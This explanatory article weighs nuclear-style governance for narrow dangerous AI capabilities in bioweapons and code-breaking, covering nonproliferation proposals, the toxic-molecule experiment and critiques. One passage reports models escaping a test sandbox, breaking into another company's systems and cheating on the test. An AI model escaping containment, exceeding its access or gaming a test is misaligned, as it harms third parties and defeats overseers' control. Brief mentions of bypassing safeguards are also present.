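# Narrow dangerous AI capabilities and whether to govern them like nuclear weapons

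## Narrow dangerous capabilities and the parts of nuclear governance

A narrow dangerous capability is an AI system's skill in one hazardous field that could enable mass harm, whether or not the system is strong in other fields. Most of the discussion is about biology, where the fear is of engineered pathogens, and cryptanalysis, which means defeating codes and signature schemes by attacking their mathematics. The best-known arrangements for stopping a weapon from spreading are the nuclear ones, which raises the question of whether governments should treat an AI system with such a capability roughly as they treat the means of making a nuclear bomb.

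People proposed governing AI like nuclear technology before they began to worry about single skills. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, was a precedent for regulating AI. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts his testimony in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Scholars have since written enough about the comparison to fill a review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Much of the debate was about AI as a whole.

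In early December 2026 the question narrowed to cryptography. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects those of the US government, warned that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. A day later the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in the preceding weeks to suspend their cryptography research, according to Lausson (2026) in *La NSA ne veut pas qu'OpenAI et Anthropic aillent trop loin*. Under this request, a small, isolated team in close contact with the agency would do any further work. The Financial Times also reported the request, and neither the NSA nor the companies confirmed or denied it, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*. US agencies also said that the recent advances did not yet pose an immediate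 and widespread threat, according to the Associated Press in *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

### Why one skill might be enough

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert who wants to build a new bioweapon doesn't need artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost everything people can. A model with powerful biological capabilities would be enough. The article concedes that some risks, including loss of human control, do depend on AGI. Its argument also relies on the jaggedness of progress so far, with AI systems outperforming people at some tasks and lagging far behind at others. If that pattern holds, the first society-wide harm will probably come from a system that excels in one dangerous field and is mediocre in the rest. This forecast will be wrong if the lagging skills catch up first.

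The idea goes back at least to 2018, when 26 authors warned about AI far less intelligent than humans. One of them, Jack Clark, expected easy-to-use software that people with bad intentions could exploit cheaply and without technical training. The Axios article *When bad AI happens to good people* (2018) contrasted this with nuclear weapons, which take serious expertise to develop and to use.

Skill in a hazardous subject is not enough to cause a catastrophe. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes that a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Musheno pictures the harmful outcome as a gate and the actor's means of reaching it as a ladder. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs (money, staff, materials), while a novice has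 almost none. AI adds some rungs, but the ones still missing matter just as much, so a model that is harmless in one person's hands can be decisive in another's. Evaluators try to measure how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means already available, which is usually called uplift.

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on the proliferation of AI-assisted weapons, distinguishes weapons that mainly require expertise from those that mainly require materials and industry. Its historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. The cult had plenty of money, but its attempts at biological weapons failed because its members did not understand the organisms they were growing; their anthrax was a vaccine strain. The essay also claims that expert advice would have made the cult's weapons many orders of magnitude deadlier. That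 is a guess, but the distinction does not depend on it. The distinction complicates the nuclear comparison, because a bomb-maker with perfect advice still needs enriched uranium or plutonium and the plant to produce it. Nuclear governance therefore developed around a weapon that takes more than know-how to build, whereas AI mainly supplies know-how.

### Specialised systems and general-purpose models

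Dangerous skills can arise in both specialised and general-purpose AI systems. A biological AI model is specialised. Its developers train it on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design biological molecules, and it may be unable to hold a conversation. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task, and it may become as good as an expert in virology or code-breaking along with everything else it learns. A model can be general-purpose without being AGI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes the two terms and counts several existing models as general-purpose.

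*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that language models mainly lower the knowledge barrier for people who lack training, while specialised biological tools could let people do things that nobody could do before. *AI and Cheap Weapons* makes much the same distinction between human-level help, which might bring existing weapons within reach of small groups, and narrowly superhuman tools, which might contribute to new ones. Specialised tools are also harder to use. Biological AI models have designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the genomes worked when researchers built them, but CSIS points out that this took experts, specially tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening.

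Generality also affects whether people could lose control of a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties. It gives the example of a future self-driving car that is highly autonomous and drives better than any person, but poses a negligible threat to human control because it can only drive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that narrow systems are unlikely to have the broad knowledge they would need to escape oversight, though it allows for exceptions, such as several narrow agents with complementary skills colluding. The main concern with a specialised system is therefore that a person will misuse it.

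General-purpose models that can act on their own pose risks beyond misuse. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking skill. Without being asked to, they had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that would help them cheat on the test.

The difference also matters to regulators, because restricting a biological AI model affects biologists, while restricting a general-purpose model because of its biological capabilities affects everyone who uses it, unless its developer can remove those capabilities and leave the others. Developers can also create dangerous capabilities without intending to build a weapon. For example, a developer may improve a model's hacking ability so that companies can test their own defences, and an attacker can then use that ability to look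 for weaknesses. Capabilities that serve both peaceful and harmful ends are called dual-use.

### The toxic-molecule test

The best-known demonstration of dual use in a specialised system came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in Raleigh, North Carolina. The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on scientific developments that may affect the treaties banning chemical and biological arms. It invited the company to speak at the 2021 conference about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins wrote in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 that the thought "had never previously struck us". Ekins reproduces the article's opening page in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

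The company had a model that proposed new molecules as possible medicines. It normally rewarded a molecule for its predicted effect on the intended target in the body and penalised it for predicted toxicity. For the conference, the researchers turned the toxicity penalty into a reward and ran the model on their own server. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that scored within their chosen threshold. The researchers recognised known chemical warfare agents among them, although the training data had contained none. Other molecules were new, and the model predicted that some of these would be more toxic than publicly known agents.

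Retellings tend to drop the word "predicted". *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for instance, describes some of the molecules as more deadly than known chemical weapons. The 40,000 molecules are a list ranked by a model's estimates. The researchers made none of them and did not assess whether anyone could. The test also had no comparison group of chemists working without AI, so it did not measure uplift. In a reply that April, *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. The objection has force, because a longer list of poisons doesn't help a would-be attacker whose difficulty lies in making and delivering one.

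The test did show how little separated the useful tool from the harmful one, and neither involved general intelligence. Drug developers need a model that recognises toxicity so they can avoid it, but someone looking for toxic compounds can use the same ability.

The Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the article before submission. The authors had left out some details, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. A handful of scientists had improvised these limits on disclosure, which no law required. Ekins later included, among the lessons of the episode, the question of whether the article should have been published at all.

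### Terms from cryptography and biology

Cryptography protects and authenticates information such as card payments, passport data and electronic signatures (The Standard, *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption*). A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message, and a key is a secret number that determines how the message is scrambled. Someone who knows the procedure but lacks the key learns nothing useful. A key of 128 binary digits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is far too many for any computer to try in turn, so cryptanalysts look for faster methods. Many ciphers repeat a scrambling step a set number of times, and each repetition is called a round. Researchers often start with a reduced-round attack, which works against a deliberately weakened version with fewer rounds but may not work against the full cipher.

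Two people who share a key must first agree on it in private, which is difficult for strangers on the internet. Public-key encryption avoids this problem by giving each person two keys, one published and one kept private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The keys are linked by a calculation that is easy to do but, as far as anyone has publicly shown, impractical to reverse. In RSA, one of the most widely used schemes, the calculation is multiplying two large prime numbers, and reversing it means recovering the primes from their product.

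Digital signatures also use a public and a private key. The owner uses the private key to compute a tag from a document, and anyone with the public key can check that the tag matches the document and was made with the owner's private key. Software companies sign their updates this way, so an attacker who could derive private keys from public ones could pass off a malicious update as genuine, as well as read private messages.

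There is no known proof that the hard direction is hard, so a single mathematical idea could break one of these schemes. People trust them because able researchers have spent decades looking for a shortcut and have published none that works at full strength. Large quantum computers, which nobody is publicly known to have built, would break RSA. Post-quantum cryptography consists of codes and signatures designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Switching to it is urgent even before anyone can break the older codes because, as the NSA warned, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later.

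A pathogen is a microbe, such as a virus or bacterium, that causes disease, and its genome contains the genetic instructions for making it. Engineering a pathogen means deliberately altering its genome, or designing a new one, to give the organism properties its maker wants. Biosecurity specialists worry about greater virulence (how severe the disease is), easier transmission, and the ability to evade vaccines or drugs. A computer can help with the design, but the rest of the work takes place in a laboratory, with materials, living organisms and repeated failure. An attack on a cipher requires nothing physical except the computers that run it.

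### What "governed like nuclear weapons" consists of

Governments rely on a combination of at least eight practices to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. These practices began at different times and target different things. Each depends on a fact about nuclear weapons that may or may not have a counterpart in AI.

| Part of nuclear governance | What it controls | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
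| Secrecy of design information | Knowledge of how to build a weapon | Few people have the knowledge, and outsiders cannot easily rediscover it |
| State ownership | Who may hold weapons, materials and key facilities | The state does the work itself or can take it over |
| Control of fissile material | The uranium or plutonium that every bomb needs | An indispensable input that is scarce, costly to make and measurable |
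| Supplier export controls | Sales of materials and equipment abroad | Few suppliers, whose governments cooperate |
| Inspections | Whether states keep to what they have declared | Things that inspectors can count or trace, and states that admit them |
| Test bans | Explosions that would prove a new design | Designers need tests, and outsiders can detect them |
| Deterrence | The use of weapons that already exist | Identifiable opponents who fear retaliation |
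| Prevention by force | A weapons programme before it succeeds | A target that the attacker can find and destroy at a bearable risk of war |

People who invoke the nuclear model may mean very different parts of it. Altman's precedent, the IAEA, is an example of inspections and the control of material. The reported NSA request is closer to secrecy, with state supervision that is mild because the companies would keep their researchers and models while the agency oversaw the work.

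The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership and control of fissile material and restricted information about the design of atomic weapons. Röhrlich observes that states still largely controlled the risky technologies when the wider international nuclear order took shape in the mid-1950s, whereas industry drives much of today's AI.

Fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, is the controllable input: something scarce and traceable that the technology cannot do without. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) names the traits that make it governable. It takes heavy capital investment to produce, it is quantifiable, and it comes through a concentrated supply chain. Because it is quantifiable, inspectors can keep accounts of it much as an auditor keeps accounts of stock. For a given facility and period they calculate

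material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

and a result too large for measurement error to explain calls for investigation. The weights of an AI model, the numbers its training produces, would defeat this sum, since a thief can copy them and leave the original where it was.

The accounts are part of what the IAEA calls safeguards. Seals and cameras guard against tampering between visits. The agency inspects facilities routinely, even without suspicion, and how often it does so depends on the type of facility, how much material it holds and how much passes through it (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, sets the legal obligations, and the IAEA checks compliance (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025). Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not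 to acquire them. In return, the nuclear-weapon states agree to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accept safeguards.

The IAEA has no power over export controls. Governments apply them and coordinate through bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Zangger Committee. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists both among its models for controlling AI chips.

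Nuclear inspection works because a nuclear programme leaves physical evidence. Inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of fissile material. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) contrasts this with AI evaluations, which can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Even nuclear inspectors struggle with undeclared sites. According to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), the discovery of Iraq's covert programme in 1991, and later of Iran's nuclear work, depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Inspectors also police a boundary that states had to negotiate. Röhrlich writes that most proliferation crises centred on opposing views of where peaceful use ends.

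Test bans rely on physical signals too. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive particles, so countries can watch for violations from abroad. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A comprehensive ban opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force. Testing a dangerous AI capability produces no comparable signal. A company can use a model to attack a cipher inside an ordinary data centre, and the electricity used does not reveal the task.

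Deterrence and force are used where other controls have failed or might fail. Deterrence leaves the weapons in place and threatens their owner with retaliation, so it needs an attacker who can be identified and has something to lose. A state fits those conditions better than an anonymous group with a copied model. Preventive force tries to stop a weapons programme before it succeeds, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. A data centre where a company is still training a model is a fixed target like a reactor, but once others have copied the finished weights, destroying the building no longer removes the capability.

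## The case for keeping these capabilities from spreading, as nuclear weapons are

Deterrence and force both work badly once many people hold copies of a dangerous model, so the case for nuclear-style governance rests mainly on acting earlier. Nonproliferation is policy that limits who may possess a dangerous technology. Its supporters reason about AI roughly as follows:

1. An AI system with great skill in one hazardous field could let a few people cause mass harm.
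2. The system is software, so copies are cheap and nobody can recall them.
3. If enough people held it, some would use it to kill.
4. Defences would come too late to prevent most of the damage.
5. Governments must therefore limit who possesses the capability, before it spreads.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defends all of these steps and builds a programme on them. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, but they don't expect the great powers to give it up.

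Hendrycks and colleagues point to Aum Shinrikyo, whose nerve gas killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. They expect that a similar group with AI guidance could do far more harm, especially with a pathogen, because a small release can grow into a worldwide epidemic. They make a similar claim about cyberattacks on power grids and water systems. In 2025 they thought only states and highly skilled specialists could carry out such attacks.

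The biological claim is the stronger of the two. In its profile *Catastrophic AI misuse*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranks bioweapons as the greatest concern and doubts that even the worst cyberattack would come close to causing extinction. It accepts that a cyberattack could lead to something worse, for example by giving the attacker access to a nuclear arsenal or to the information needed for a bioweapon. Most of the harm from code-breaking would likewise depend on what the attacker did with the access it gave.

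*AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that some narrow, near-term capabilities could be as dangerous as those that require superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people in every field. One example is mirror bacteria, whose cells are built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they could spread through people, animals and plants. An AI that was superhuman only at biological research might supply the skill to make them. The essay concludes that governments should start screening advanced models and controlling their release now.

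Later the essay says that narrow tools "pale in comparison" to superintelligence, which would outdo people at strategy as well as engineering. This is compatible with the earlier claim if that one is about the worst single disaster and this one is about overall power. The phrase "near-term" is harder to defend, because nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and Hendrycks and colleagues, who also fear them, say creating one would be formidably hard.

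The second step can happen in two ways. Someone may steal a model's weights or publish them, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to publishing a bioweapon "cookbook" that anyone could then use indefinitely. Someone may also train a model with weapons skills from scratch, which becomes cheaper as algorithms become more efficient. *AI and Cheap Weapons* is more concerned about this second route. In the discussion below the essay, its author compares it to cryptography, which governments once controlled but which spread as computing became cheap. If the comparison holds, guarding today's weights only delays the spread, and the value of the delay depends on what governments do in the meantime.

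### Easy nukes

The third step draws mainly on a thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that a bomb had turned out to need only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a particular way, rather than uranium or plutonium.

Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Even if he convinced the US government to ban nuclear physics outside its own guarded laboratories, physicists shut out of their field would wonder why, and some would work it out. Spies and careless employees would leak the secret, and scientists abroad would discover it independently.

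The government could then try to confiscate glass and batteries, since metal is too common to ban, but some people would hide theirs. Extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, society survives without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance and with summary execution for possessing banned materials.

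Nick Bostrom uses the term "Type-1 vulnerability" for a technology so destructive and so easy to use that a small number of people would almost certainly devastate civilisation with it. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" because they would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. The definition assumes that, much as now, police cannot watch everyone and no global authority can reliably make states cooperate. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

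A weapon could be harder to make than one built from glass and a battery and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. He then imagines that the same team could, in a year, make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. He expects civilisation would then end within a few years, since one success is enough and groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda have already sought biological weapons. This second case is closer to what people fear from AI in biology, which is that making such a weapon would still take effort but far less expertise.

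Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology exists. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

The thought experiment is also a problem for the fifth step, because nonproliferation fails in a world of easy nukes, where the secret gets out and the ingredients are everywhere. Bostrom's general remedy is much stronger policing and global governance, including real-time worldwide surveillance. For biology, he also suggests narrower measures, such as leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. The case for nonproliferation therefore requires dangerous AI to be easy to use but hard to obtain, which depends on whether governments can control chips or model weights as they control uranium.

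### A worked example of misuse

Bostrom argues that if each person has even a small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, then with enough able people an attack becomes almost certain. The numbers below are invented and only show how the reasoning works. Let *p* be the chance that an able person carries out an attack in a given year, and set it at 1 in 100,000. If *N* people are able, the chance of at least one attack that year is

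1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| People able to attack | Average attacks per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The example assumes that people decide independently. If the 100,000 people belonged to groups of ten that always acted together, and each group had the same 1 in 100,000 chance, the yearly chance of at least one attack would fall from 63% to about 10%. Imitation would instead increase the risk. Bostrom expects a first attack to give many more people the idea, so attacks might come in clusters.

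It also assumes that everyone is equally likely to attack. Variation between people hardly matters by itself, because the result depends on the sum of their individual chances. A difference between the people who are able to attack now and those whom AI would add would matter. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects such a difference in an essay quoted in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argues that mass destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the risk has stayed fairly low while only a small, highly trained group had the ability. If he is right that AI would extend it to disturbed people who could never have completed the training, the average chance that an able person attacks would rise along with the number of able people.

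The last assumption is that every attempt succeeds. If only one in a hundred succeeded, 100,000 able people would bring the yearly chance back to about 1%. Aum Shinrikyo's failures with biological weapons are a reason to account for failed attempts.

Nobody knows the real value of *p*. In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, 73% of the AI researchers asked about this risk were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. The survey didn't separate how likely they thought this was from how bad it would be, so it doesn't give a probability.

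Dividing *p* by 100 lowers the risk as much as dividing *N* by 100, so the formula alone is no reason to prefer limiting possession over reducing *p*. Governments already try to reduce *p* through policing and the threat of punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues favour limiting capability because they consider rogue actors less predictable than states and so harder to deter.

### Why defences might come too late

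If defenders could stop most attacks, letting a capability spread might make everyone safer. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore start by asking whether a dual-use technology favours attack or defence. They would let it spread widely if it favours defence, and restrict it if it favours attack and the harm could grow to a catastrophe. They consider it debatable whether to restrict a technology that favours attack but whose harm stays local.

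Supporters of restriction would limit AI capabilities for both engineering pathogens and attacking critical infrastructure. A pathogen multiplies while researchers are still looking for a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. An attacker on infrastructure needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, and operators may leave even known flaws unrepaired for years or decades, a delay called "patch lag". Some machines cannot stop running for an update, and sometimes the company that wrote the software no longer exists.

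The authors concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient. Hacking skill can therefore favour attackers against a water plant and defenders against a browser, so a single rule for all hacking skill would be wrong for some targets. The argument is more straightforward for pathogens, if AI does make them easier to produce.

### The programme of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang

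Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls on the hardware that trains and runs AI systems, on the weights and research behind them, and on what users can do with them.

The proposed hardware controls, called compute security, would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer, while buyers with a good record would only have to report each resale or move. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits, and owners would have to prove that they had destroyed obsolete chips. The proposal is modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.

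Chips can also help enforce the rules in ways that uranium cannot. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to reach it from several known points, which is usually enough to tell which country it is in. The manufacturer could make it stop working if it left the permitted area or failed to receive a periodic authorisation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but do not claim they would end it.

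The argument for focusing on chips is that the computing power used for a model has a correlation of over 95% with its performance on standard tests. That figure covers performance across many tests together, so it doesn't show how much computing power a single hazardous skill needs. A specialised biological AI model might need much less than a leading chatbot.

Information security would protect model weights and research ideas, much as governments restrict access to weapon designs. Companies would limit access to the weights to employees who need it, watch for insiders who might leak them, and vet new staff more thoroughly than US law now allows. Governments would share what they know about hackers' methods. The authors aim to stop terrorists and ideological leakers, and think it implausible to keep out the most capable states. Trying to do that would drive away the Chinese nationals who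 make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as skilled as an expert virologist, and cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, as a precedent.

In this proposal, AI security means safeguards against misuse of systems that the public can use. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and filter both the questions and the answers. Customers with a legitimate need, such as virologists, could get fuller access by proving who they are. Companies that sell synthetic DNA already screen orders in a similar way. The government would test the safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified.

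The authors depart from nuclear practice on one point. They doubt that an agency could keep licence conditions up to date when the best safeguards change every year, so they would make developers presumptively liable for part of the damage if someone used their system to cause great harm. But 80,000 Hours lists licences for the most advanced systems among its promising approaches and cites nuclear technology as the model.

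A US government attempt to directly restrict a model shows why identity checks matter. Anthropic released Fable, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from it. *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that the company shut everyone out because it could not tell foreigners from Americans.

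Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a method for getting around Fable's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* quotes this statement and replies that arguing over the power of one model misses the point, because a later one will be powerful enough. Schneier on Security also considers the general rise in capability the real problem, but concludes that restricting one model therefore won't help. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that such controls will concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while the weaknesses in computer systems remain.

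Hendrycks and colleagues are better known for a deterrence proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which concerns states racing to build superintelligence. A state that feared a rival's project would threaten to sabotage it, at first by spying and hacking and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. The argument for nonproliferation is separate and concerns small groups and pariah states, so someone can reject the deterrence proposal and still accept the controls on chips, weights and users.

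### The argument for state direction

The programme leaves AI companies in private hands rather than setting up a government "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, partly because rivals could spot the project's site by satellite and would have reason to attack it. In 2026 other writers argued that if AI really is like a nuclear weapon, private control is unacceptable.

The occasion was a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for US adversaries.

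Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, took the government's side on the main question in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published that March. Amodei had recently said that selling advanced AI chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson considered what would follow if the comparison were literally true, and argued that the United States would never let a private company with nuclear weapons dictate terms to its military. In his view, either Anthropic "accepts a subservient position relative to the U.S. government", leaving Congress and the President to decide how its models are used, or the government "destroys Anthropic or removes Amodei".

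Thompson's argument depends on models becoming more powerful. He wrote that current models were obviously not powerful enough to rival the US military, but he was concerned with where they were heading. His argument also depends on AI upsetting the balance of power between a company and a state, which a narrow skill might not do.

Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, gave a version of the argument that fits narrow capabilities better. He starts from the principle that a state must keep a monopoly on the use of force. Americans may own guns, but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. The owner of a single bomb could not defeat the US military, but the military could not stop that person from destroying a city, so by his reasoning even one such weapon justifies state control. Smith expects advanced AI to become at least as powerful and concludes that "the U.S.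 government shouldn't be expected to allow private companies to possess nukes".

Smith also worries about what members of the public could do with AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Agents may soon be able to help an angry teenager obtain a lethal virus, yet anyone can use them without a licence. He recognises that restricting them would have drawbacks. People can kill with cars too, and governments allow cars because the economy depends on them. But he suspects that governments have not restricted agents mainly because nobody has yet used one for a terrible attack.

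Smith quotes an opposing view from the policy writer Dean Ball. Ball agreed that a company probably should not set military policy, but thought the government should simply have cancelled the contract. He argued that by threatening Anthropic's whole business, the government had told every American company that its property was safe only while it obeyed. Smith also dislikes the administration's methods, but he doesn't think they change the underlying conflict between companies and states.

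The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. A government directing a company might own it, command it or only supervise some of its research, as in the NSA's reported request about cryptography.

State direction does not necessarily mean nonproliferation either. Thompson wants elected officials to have the final say over Anthropic, yet in the same Stratechery article he defends open-source AI because he thinks the best defence against AI will be more AI. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, would leave the companies private but stop their most dangerous models from spreading.

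## The case against nuclear weapons as the model

Hendrycks, Thompson and Smith disagree about who should control AI, but they all base their arguments on the comparison with nuclear weapons. Other writers think the comparison is a mistake. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) made that case about a month after Altman's Senate testimony, and critics have since given several separate reasons for the same conclusion. Most of them were writing about AI as a whole.

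### AI as a general-purpose technology

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make a detailed version of this case in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and weapons are still the use of nuclear technology that matters most in relations between states. AI, by contrast, has uses in almost every industry, and companies profit by making their models widely available. Limiting who may have AI would therefore conflict with the interests of businesses across much of the economy.

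Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. It works because its members control plutonium and enriched uranium, which outsiders cannot easily get elsewhere. Chips are AI's closest equivalent, but smugglers already move them, Chinese firms may learn to make them, and better algorithms could reduce the need for them. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls delay the spread of a technology but deny that they can prevent it.

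They also argue that a state gains enormously from even one crude nuclear weapon, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves. A treaty on AI would therefore have no obvious threshold to enforce.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) find no line between peaceful and military AI. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States uses this difference in its nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. But the same AI system that helps chemists find a drug might help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The nuclear line is less clear than they suggest, since states have repeatedly disputed where peaceful use ends, but it at least gives inspectors something to look for.

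Klyman and Piliero also point to the number of developers. In 2023, companies worldwide built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. They would therefore regulate conduct more than possession. Their precedents include the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, which left both countries' hacking abilities intact. They also cite the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restrained how the two militaries behaved near each other without limiting their fleets.

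Horowitz and Kahn worry that a nuclear-style regime would raise false hopes and use up effort that could go into technical standards. They prefer models such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

The best reply is that officials once expected nuclear limits to fail too. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reports that in the early 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought eight more states might have the bomb by 1973 and that its cost might then fall by a factor of two to five. Four of the eight (Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany) still have no nuclear weapons. This is a reason not to assume that limits on AI will fail, though even a cheap bomb can't be copied the way a computer file can.

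Supporters can also say that Horowitz and Kahn are criticizing a more ambitious policy than the one proposed. Hendrycks and colleagues are worried about terrorists and pariah states, so their policy could still achieve its aim if Chinese chipmakers caught up. Freely downloadable models are a much bigger problem for that aim. Klyman and Piliero note that anyone can download many models just one generation behind the best, and that removing a model's safeguards by further training is cheap.

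Horowitz and Kahn are least convincing on weapons knowledge. They say it is uncertain whether AI poses a real danger here, and that AI is only one of several things that could help a country acquire such weapons. Having more physics PhDs is another, and governments don't regulate degrees like weapons. But a physicist takes years to train and can refuse to help. A model with the same skill could help many people at once, including small groups that could never recruit a physicist.

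### AI as industrialisation

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects the comparison for a different reason in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2026). He was responding to Thompson's claim that the United States would never let a private owner of nuclear weapons dictate terms to its military, and to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had compared leaving superintelligence to a start-up with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. Patel agrees that entrusting such a technology to private companies is crazy, but he does not see why the Pentagon or the White House would handle it better.

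Patel says a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI is closer to industrialisation, which changed every part of the economy. If governments had applied Thompson's reasoning to the Industrial Revolution, they could have requisitioned any factory and destroyed any business that refused their terms. Free societies did not do this, even though industrialisation made aerial bombing, chemical weapons and eventually nuclear weapons possible. They restricted the particular weapons and left the rest of industry alone. Patel would likewise ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, that would be just as unacceptable if a person carried them out without AI. He also wants laws against government abuses such as mass surveillance.

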